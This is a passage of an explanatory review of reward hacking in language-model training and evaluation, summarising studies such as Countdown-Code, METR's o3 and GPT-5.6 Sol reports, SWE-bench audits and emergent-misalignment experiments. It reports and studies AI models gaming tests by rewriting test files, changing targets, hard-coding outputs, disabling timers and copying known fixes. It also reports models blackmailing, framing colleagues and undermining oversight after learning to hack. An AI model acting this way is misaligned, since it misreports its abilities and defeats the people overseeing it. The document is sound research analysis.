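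*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such gaps affect training. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105, most of them different. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extra tests. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new problems, scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

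The extra reward came mostly from 77 of the 250 problems, which a check before training had flagged as having weak tests. On those, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. This share didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. GRPO partly explains this, because when a group of answers contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, the two get the same reward and the update doesn't favour the wrong one. Weak tests therefore inflated the reward without teaching the model to exploit them, though 400 steps with a small model aren't enough to show what longer training would do.

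A verifier that checks only the result also ignores the reasons for it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can check the reasons exactly. A model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, citing some of the request's ten features, such as the user's role. Only 124,416 different requests are possible, so a program can work out which features settled each decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with different rewards, then scored its reasons on policies it had not trained on:

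| What the reward checks | True score before | True score after |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reasons | 0.731 | 0.871 |
| The decision only | 0.731 | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.731 | 0.667 |

The first row supports the case for verifiable rewards, since an exact check improved the explanations. Under the second reward, nearly every answer gave the right decision and earned full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in reward to learn from, and the model didn't learn to game anything. The third reward had no penalty for irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. Its score under that reward reached 0.940, and one late answer cited eight features when only three mattered. In ten replication runs, this reward always gave worse results than the exact one, but the size of the difference varied too much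 to rely on.

A model may also be able to change the verifier's own files. Coding agents often have permission to edit the folder they work in, which may contain the tests.

### Types of exploit

Exploits differ in the access and skill they require, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling them into a single rate.

The simplest way to game tests is to fit the answer to test cases that the model can see. An agent asked to write a compiler for *SpecBench* instead produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

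A model can also skip the task and still give an answer that the verifier accepts. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that explains why some toy trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which labels every example correctly but doesn't help classify a new train. Other answers disguised the same list as a rule.

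Some exploits change the problem, the test file or the measuring tools, such as the timer in a task that rewards fast code. Others copy a correct answer left in the system's cache.

If the verifier includes an LLM judge, the policy can confuse the judge. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a training run in which an agent filled its actions with increasingly complex code until the judge passed them by mistake. Adding a style check stopped this.

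### Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) study exploits that change the problem or the test. They wanted a task with a realistic loophole and an exact, easily computed measure of true success. They based it on the Countdown numbers game, in which a player must combine several numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target.

The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and another with the test. It returns edited versions of both. It can therefore fill in a correct expression, change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

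The training reward is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 if it doesn't, plus a basic reward for correct formatting. A separate program checks the expression against the original numbers and target, and its result doesn't affect training. An answer counts as a hack if the test passes but the separate program rejects the expression.

In one puzzle, the model must use arithmetic to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After a few failed attempts, one trained model changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Another replaced the test with a function that always returns "True". The puzzle has a solution, 83 − 10 − 96 ÷ 6, though both models had doubted that one existed.

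Khalifa and colleagues first applied GRPO directly to eight open models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to game the test, and they began doing so as their true success levelled off. The other six got better at the puzzles without learning to exploit the loophole, which was available throughout. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model sometimes produces it, and most of these models apparently almost never did.

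### What earlier fine-tuning contributed

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. Because the test could be gamed, these cheats passed too and made up 1.2% of the data, or about 190 examples.

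Models fine-tuned on this data at first still almost never gamed the test. During reinforcement learning, some began to do so, often within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had resisted the loophole before, gamed more than 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation, and their true success fell. The gaming rate stayed close to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

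The researchers then removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B. Gaming stayed near zero and true success reached about 78%, so the gaming in this model depended on those roughly 190 examples. The 78% also suggests why gaming displaced honest solutions. Even a well-trained model solves only about four in five puzzles, while rewriting the test earns the reward almost every time. Once the policy occasionally rewrites the test, GRPO gives those answers an above-average reward.

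In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. The models started gaming earlier when more of the examples were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B reached a gaming rate of about 80% with all three mixtures, although it had stayed below 20% after training on the full dataset. The 5% mixture contains 100 cheats, fewer than the full dataset, so the proportion of cheats seems to matter more than their number.

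After fine-tuning on the same 5% mixture, Qwen2.5-3B gamed about 19% of puzzles, compared with 60% without any fine-tuning. The 1,900 honest solutions in the mixture may have helped it solve more puzzles without the loophole.

The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B without fine-tuning always changed the target. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught both a specific exploit and a tendency to cheat. This is plausible because o4-mini's cheats included changes to the test, but the two models also differ in size.

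### Does the habit carry over to other tasks?

Khalifa and colleagues next gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCode. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A language model, GPT-5-nano, labelled a solution as gaming if it copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed value chosen to pass them.

Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share labelled as gaming rose from 4% for the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 3% to 38%. Qwen3-8B was at 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning had the larger effect on that model. On the harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were between 10% and 14%.

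The exploit had changed from rewriting the test to writing the expected outputs into the program, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than one trick. But the HumanEval prompt was worded much like the training prompt, and both included the statement that the model would earn a reward only if the test passed. The results show transfer only between coding tasks with similar instructions. The rates also depend on GPT-5-nano's labels, which in some cases agreed only moderately with human labels.

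### Gaming, overfitting and ordinary bugs

A policy can also do well in training because it has memorised the training problems. This is ordinary overfitting. Two changes to the evaluation help to tell it apart from gaming:

| Why the reward is high | New problems, same verifier | Same problems, stricter verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised correct answers | Reward falls | Reward holds |
| Gaming the verifier | Reward holds | Reward falls |
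| Real skill | Reward holds | Reward holds |

Countdown-Code's trained models kept gaming on puzzles they had never seen, so they had not simply memorised answers.

A stricter verifier catches both gaming and bugs that the tests miss, so the table doesn't distinguish them. Khalifa and colleagues therefore looked at the code. One HumanEval problem asks for the largest number below n that divides n evenly. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the trained Qwen2.5-7B wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment that it had overridden the implementation to pass the test. Khalifa and colleagues counted this as gaming. On a LeetCode problem, Qwen3-8B wrote a reasonable general method that missed one boundary case, which they counted as a bug.

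*SpecBench* doesn't distinguish gaming from honest failure. In each of its 30 programming tasks, the visible tests check features one at a time, while hidden tests combine them. A database might pass separate tests for joining tables and grouping rows, then fail when one query does both. The benchmark counts the whole gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking, and the gap grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The lookup-table compiler was clearly gaming the tests, but an agent that tried and failed to make two features work together would produce the same kind of gap.

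### Gaming simple rules about images

Developers also use simple programs to score tasks that have no single correct answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that read both images and text to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse dangerous ones. They compared three rewards:

- R1 looks for standard refusal phrases. A refusal earns 3 points on a dangerous question and loses 1.5 on a harmless one. Any other response loses 3 points on a dangerous question and earns 1.5 on a harmless one.
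- R2 gives this check less weight and adds points for words shared with a reference answer, much as ROUGE-1 does.
- R3 also rewards naming things in the image, using a list of words prepared in advance, and penalises words found in neither that list nor the reference.

The researchers built R1 to favour refusal. When it is unclear whether a question is dangerous, refusing has the higher expected score if the estimated chance of danger is above one third. For harmless questions, R1 also rewards any response except a refusal, even if the response is wrong.

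A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then labelled each answer as a hack or not, with access to the image, the danger label and the reference answer. Yao and colleagues used its labels for two measures. The Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of all the trained policy's answers that are hacks. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR) is the same share among answers that earned a higher reward than the starting model's answer to the same question:

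NRFR = P( hack | r(trained answer) > r(starting answer) )

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are hacks, and 50 of the 100 earned more reward than the starting model's answers. If 25 of those 50 are hacks, the RHR is 40% (40 of 100) and the NRFR is 50% (25 of 50). Hacks are then more common among the answers that gained reward than among all answers.

The NRFR was higher than the RHR for R1 and R2 with both the 2-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. Yao and colleagues infer from this that reinforcement learning created new failures. The NRFR alone can't show this, because it doesn't account for whether the starting model's answer was also a hack. Direct comparisons of quality are better evidence. On a ten-point scale, the judge scored answers from models trained with R1 lower than the starting models' answers, by an average of 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest.

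This table gives the RHR on clearly harmless or dangerous questions:

| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2 | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| R3 | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models gamed less under every reward, and R2 reduced gaming at every size. Yet even with R2, 26.4% of the largest model's answers were worse than the starting model's, although its answers were slightly better on average. Adding ambiguous questions to training and testing raised the share of worse answers, which reached 48.1% for the smallest model with R1.

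R3 checked more than R2 but produced more hacks, perhaps because a policy can earn R3's extra points by naming objects without using what the image shows. The difference was small, at 2.2 points or about seven of the 320 test answers, though the direction was the same at all four sizes. In a separate task about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced R3's word list with a judge that looked at the image. The RHR was 10.0% with R2 alone and 8.5% with the judge added. They conclude that extra evidence in a reward helps only if the verifier is reliable. But the task changed along with the verifier, and the same model acted as the judge in the reward and counted the hacks.

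### Do stronger models find more exploits?

A stronger model is better at finding exploits, but it also solves more tasks legitimately, which leaves fewer for it to game. If a model solves a task legitimately with probability s and, when it fails, finds an exploit with probability f, it games the task with probability (1 − s) · f. For example, a weak model with s and f both at 0.05 would game about 5% of tasks, a middling model with s at 0.4 and f at 0.8 would game 48%, and a strong model with s at 0.95 and f at 1 would game 5%. On harder tasks, s is lower, so the strong model would game a larger share.

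This simple model can fit results that seem to conflict. In Countdown-Code, the fine-tuned models that gamed most had 7 or 8 billion parameters, while two smaller ones had gaming rates below 20%. Yao and colleagues found that larger models gamed less, but the exploit in their study was refusal, which takes hardly any skill to find. In *SpecBench*, stronger models also had smaller gaps, perhaps partly because they wrote better software.

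Results on Helff and colleagues' 1,000 logic tasks show both effects. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, while the stronger GPT-5 took only four. Across all models, over 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a coding benchmark, found less gaming in models that solved more problems, but its results don't rule out that those models would game harder problems instead.

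Gaming depends on the type of training as well as the model's skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase reflects skill, because the models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to exploit it before the training.

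RLVR doesn't always have this effect. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in two OLMo-3 models trained with it, but they found 13 in OLMo-3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer.

The formula also assumes that a model tries to solve the task honestly before it tries to cheat. Countdown-Code shows that training can remove this preference. Some models stopped producing correct solutions that they had been able to find earlier.

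### Do better tests help?

Helff and colleagues tested a stricter verifier for the train puzzles, which renames all the trains before checking the answer. A list of names then fails, but a rule about red cars still works. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in which verifier supplied the reward. With the ordinary verifier, the reward kept rising after about step 250 while the score under the stricter verifier levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

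This is strong evidence that the verifier's weakness caused the gaming, although it comes from only two runs. But renaming closes only one loophole. A "rule" that described each eastbound train by its complete set of features would still pass after the renaming and be useless for new trains. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found exploitable bugs in verifiers for mathematics, tool use and code, and recommends searching for such gaps automatically before training starts.

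In Zhang's experiment, stricter tests removed the inflated reward but hardly improved the model's ability on new problems. Zhang also audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed only about 48% as wrong. The others included correct programs that faulty tests had rejected, so a policy trained on the stricter tests would sometimes lose reward for correct work.

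## How does gaming distort the published scores of current models?

Zhang's faulty tests were part of a training set. Developers also use the same kinds of tests to evaluate finished models, and they publish the results. A model that learned to exploit such tests in training may do so again during evaluation.

An evaluation doesn't change the model's weights, so a high score brings no reward. Models still cheat on evaluations run by METR, a nonprofit that tests new AI models. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR treats this as evidence of what the models learned in training. It reasons that training rewarded exploits and that its own tasks are probably similar enough to the training tasks for the habit to carry over.

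Poolside caught one of its models gaming a benchmark during training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a reinforcement-learning run in which the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software, rose 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That score would have topped the leaderboard, but other benchmarks showed no such jump. The model had found the reference solutions in the record of past changes that came with each task.

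### Cheating on METR's tasks in 2025

METR's 2025 report found that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that hacking may be more common on RE-Bench because the model can read the whole scoring function, but the tasks may also be harder, and the program that runs the model is different from the one used for HCAST.

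In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer timed the program and compared its output with a known answer. o3's program found the answer that the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, so a misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain this case.

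Instructions against hacking barely helped. On another task, METR gave o3 several versions of the prompt, 20 times each, and counted how often its first response contained a plan to hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the share was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs each, these differences are too small to show which wording works best.

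METR's counts probably miss some hacks. Its staff looked for unusually high scores or had another model read the transcripts, then checked the suspicious runs by hand. When they tried both methods on runs from an older model, they found five hacks in total, only two of which turned up with both methods.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A year later, cheating was common enough to determine a measurement's result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent program. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

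The result METR wanted was Sol's 50% time horizon. This is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. It is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve to the results:

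P(success) = σ( b · (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the horizon.

Suppose a model attempts a one-hour task and a 16-hour task ten times each. It solves the one-hour task honestly nine times. On the 16-hour task, four attempts succeed honestly, three fail, and three pass by cheating. The table shows the model's time horizon under each way of counting the cheating runs, next to METR's estimates for Sol.

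| Cheating runs count as | Invented model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR drops them) | 24 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 91 hours | over 270 hours | – |

Three of the 20 runs change the hypothetical model's horizon almost ninefold. The two longer estimates also exceed the longest task the model attempted, so they depend on extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

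METR doesn't consider any of Sol's three figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. That figure is too low if Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and too high if METR missed any cheating. Dropping the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting the cheating runs as successes treats exploits as engineering skill and produces a figure far beyond the range that the tasks can measure.

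METR therefore judged Sol's abilities instead from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend. On that basis, it believed that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. This approach is reasonable, but gaming could have affected those benchmark scores too. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published summary, though it reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

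In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of three investigators who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents probably broke in to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

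### Two DeepSeek models with different training

METR's reports show that current models cheat, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, that share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by fine-tuning it on examples, and trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Thaman gave both models the same tools and multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through log files.

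The benchmark records success and exploits separately, so a run can count as both. One task requires a model to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. In one run, o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers intended for the grader and copied them in two steps. Its answer was correct, so a success rate alone would not show the exploit.

V3's exploit rate was 0.6% (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero's was 13.9% (95% interval 10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four groups of tasks. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in everything that came after the initial training. V3's fine-tuning may have discouraged shortcuts that the base model would already have taken, in which case part of the gap would come from that fine-tuning and not from R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian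 and colleagues provide a better test of reinforcement learning's effect by comparing four pairs of models before and after it, and gaming rose in all four.

The exact rates also don't deserve much trust, although a gap of 13 points could remain even with considerable error. Thaman describes ten instances of each group of tasks with six steps each, plus 35 chains of linked tasks per model, which gives at most 95 observations per group. Any rate above zero should therefore be at least 1%. Yet the paper reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3, which can't be simple shares of that sample.

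Success rates alone would hide most of the differences between models in this benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks and o3 on 87.9%, but Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits, while o3 had an exploit rate of 11.8%. Making the tasks harder while keeping the same loopholes raised the exploit rates to 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and 19.6% for o3, although the Opus 4.5 increase, taken alone, could be due to chance. All 13 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

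When Thaman closed many of the loopholes, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, but the average success rate barely changed, falling from 83.2% to 82.8%. Hidden checks had already rejected many faked results, and models could often complete the tasks legitimately once the shortcuts were gone.

### Broken tests and gamed tests

A published score can also be wrong when no model cheats. A broken test can reject an honest attempt that is correct or accept one that is incomplete. A model games a test when it passes without doing the work the test was meant to check. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "data defects" from "evaluation exploits" in the same way. SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, has had both problems.

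Each SWE-bench task gives the model a real bug report and the software as it was before the repair. The model's version must then pass hidden tests from the original repair. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen the tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these, which o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

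At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, only one particular implementation could pass the tests. For example, one test file imported a function by a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a working fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the task description.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If honest solutions always failed those tasks, no model could score above about 84% without cheating. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

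Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, but the model's reasoning named both the parameter and the later software version that introduced it. The model had probably seen this information in training. OpenAI then probed one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports clear signs of such leakage on more than 65% of the tasks for every model tested. Memorisation inflates a score even if the tests are sound and the model exploits nothing during the evaluation.

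OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 27.4% as broken, and human engineers identified 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, and others covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

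The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, at least 8 to 14 percentage points of the top score came from broken tasks. Models may have passed these by guessing the missing requirements, benefiting from weak tests or finding the answers somewhere.

According to The Decoder, the ranking service Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect of such copying for Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful ones, mostly from the public web. When Jain removed the record of past changes and blocked most internet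 access, the score of Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Cheating can therefore be much more common than the inflation in a model's score suggests. Opus 4.8 retrieved the repair and passed on about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks without help. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in another test. One model had copied reference solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them when the researchers blocked the code-hosting site GitHub.

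Even moderate inflation can distort how much newer models appear to have improved. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access and by 6.0 points under Jain's restrictions. The restrictions could also have hindered legitimate work, such as reading documentation, but this is unlikely to explain much of the change because Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

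Unlike gaming, broken tests mostly lower scores. To build the new version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. By their classification, 403 had a defect that can make correct solutions fail, and 56 had one that makes a task too easy. The 480 include many small technical repairs, so they don't contradict OpenAI's lower estimate. The researchers also blocked internet access and graded every solution in a clean copy of the software. On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%. Strict tests could thus lower a score on the old version while copied repairs raised it, so the two errors would partly cancel. The new version still can't rule out memorised repairs, because the software is public.

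### Why the rates should not be pooled

These studies don't add up to a general rate at which models cheat. Even o3 on its own has no single rate:

| Set-up | What counts | Rate for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| METR, HCAST | Runs with a confirmed hack | 0.7% |
| METR, RE-Bench | Runs with a confirmed hack | about 30% |
| METR, one task, original prompt | First responses that plan a hack | 80% |
| Thaman, standard tasks | Steps or chains with a logged exploit | 11.8% |
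| Thaman, harder tasks | Steps or chains with a logged exploit | 19.6% |

An average of METR's first two rates would depend on the mix of tasks. It would be about 2% with 95 HCAST runs for every five RE-Bench runs, and about 15% with equal numbers. Most of the other rates can't go into the same average because they count different things. Jain's 63%, for instance, is a share of successful attempts only. Most of those attempts copied a repair from the public web, which was impossible in Thaman's tests because the models had no internet access.

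*EvalSafetyGap* calls the cases that METR described examples from particular tasks and agent programs, "not prevalence estimates". The choice of agent program can change a model's score, so *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) runs every model through the same one. Jain recorded more attempts to cheat when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

Comparisons within one set-up are safer, but they don't always generalise to others. Rogero notes that more capable models generally cheated more in Cursor's tests, except for OpenAI's GPT models, but cheated less in *SpecBench*. Both results could be right, because models in Cursor's tests could look up an existing fix, while the gaps in *SpecBench* also include honest failures, which become rarer as models get better at programming.

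## Does learning to game a metric change behaviour elsewhere?

A coding model that copies a known fix inflates one benchmark score. The harm would be greater if training on such exploits also changed how the model behaves when there is no score to game. The model might learn only a specific trick, such as ending a program before its tests run. It might learn to look for weaknesses in evaluators generally. Or it might start to behave differently on unrelated tasks, such as giving medical advice.

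Khalifa and colleagues saw gaming carry over from number puzzles to ordinary programming problems, which is some evidence that models can learn a general habit of gaming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when training on a narrow task also makes a model act against the intentions of its developers and users in unrelated situations. The term comes from a 2025 experiment in which models learned to write insecure code without warning the user (recounted in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Those models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

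### From flattery to reward tampering

In 2024, Denison and colleagues tested whether small exploits lead to larger ones. They trained language-model assistants on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, from flattering the user to tampering with the reward. Wang and colleagues report that success at early, simple kinds of gaming made later exploits more likely. In some cases, a model tampered with its reward without any training on tampering.

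The tasks were deliberately easy to game, and each stage rewarded the model for gaming them. The experiment shows that training on a mild exploit can lead to a worse one, but not how often ordinary training has this effect. All of the exploits were ways to raise a score, so they reveal little about how the model behaves when nothing is being scored.

### Fine-tuning on harmless hacks

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examined how models behave elsewhere after learning to game a metric. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of low-stakes gaming, similar to repeating a phrase like "the council" to raise a word-overlap score. According to Wang and colleagues, the models then used new exploits in new settings. Thaman notes that they also produced unrelated harmful behaviour "in some cases".

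Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data and again found some emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on the dataset's control set, which contains very similar examples in which the assistant does nothing wrong, did not have this effect. The misalignment therefore seems to depend on the exploits, not just on fine-tuning or the format of the examples.

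Harmless-looking behaviour other than gaming can also have this effect. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This produced some emergent misalignment, while training on answers that expressed popular tastes did not. The unusual answers didn't exploit an evaluator, so a learned habit of exploiting evaluators can't always be the cause. Training on any sufficiently odd answers, including ones that game a task, may move a model away from its usual helpful character.

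The models in *School of Reward Hacks* also learned by imitating pre-written exploits, whereas a model normally learns to game a reward from its own high-scoring answers.

### Hacks in Anthropic's coding environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study from Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models in production coding environments that had exploitable tests. They made sure the models knew about the exploits by describing them in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) or by first training the models on synthetic documents about them. Models that learned to hack later reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and, in some evaluations, acted to undermine human oversight.

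This experiment is closer to ordinary training than the two earlier ones, because the tasks were realistic and the models earned rewards for their own exploits. It still doesn't show what happens in ordinary training, where nobody gives the model a list of exploits.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting. They kept the exploitable tests but added a sentence to the training prompt to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, report that the resulting models still hacked but did not become more broadly misaligned. Inoculation therefore limits what else the model learns from hacking, but it doesn't make the coding scores more accurate.

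### A replication with an open model

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so a correct program would fail. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and they included hints about these exploits in the system prompt. For comparison, they trained some models in an environment without these loopholes.

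Three tests measured misalignment. In the largest, one language model invented conversations from 101 starting scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge rated the results on eight scales. In another, the tested model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. The third gave it an opportunity to commit blackmail. The overall score averages the eight ratings and the failure rates on the other two tests.

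Across five training runs, misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, and it did not rise in runs where they never learned to hack. Other models were trained with an inoculation prompt, one version of which included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never hacked.

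This result supports both of Anthropic's main findings from outside the company, in a simple environment that other researchers can inspect. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because eight of the ten parts of the score come from the same set of conversations, and some of the scales overlap, such as "concerning", "disappointing" and "needs attention". Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ran the conversations and judged all three tests. A higher average could reflect either many mildly bad answers or a few very harmful ones.

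### Why permission might stop the spread

Tan and colleagues suggest that a model becomes misaligned because the training examples look like evidence of bad intent. An inoculation prompt gives another explanation for those examples.

Suppose an assistant is either well-meaning or malicious, and the chance that it is malicious is 1%. A malicious assistant games half of its tasks. A well-meaning one games 1% of them without permission, but half of them if the prompt says that gaming is allowed. Bayes' rule gives these chances that the assistant is malicious:

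| Tasks gamed in a row | Without permission | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 34% | 1% |
| 2 | 96% | 1% |

When gaming is permitted, a malicious assistant and a well-meaning one are equally likely to do it, so gaming isn't evidence of malice. Training doesn't carry out this calculation, but it could have a similar effect. A general change towards malice makes the gamed examples more probable only if gaming wasn't permitted.

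Tan and colleagues also describe the effect in terms of surprise, defined as −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the training answer. Fine-tuning reduces surprise. If an inoculation prompt raises p from 1% to 50%, surprise falls from 4.6 to 0.7 before training starts. The model then has less to learn from the example, so training should change it less in ways that affect other prompts.

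For example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. The prompt already told the model to use Spanish, so training mainly taught it to use capitals.

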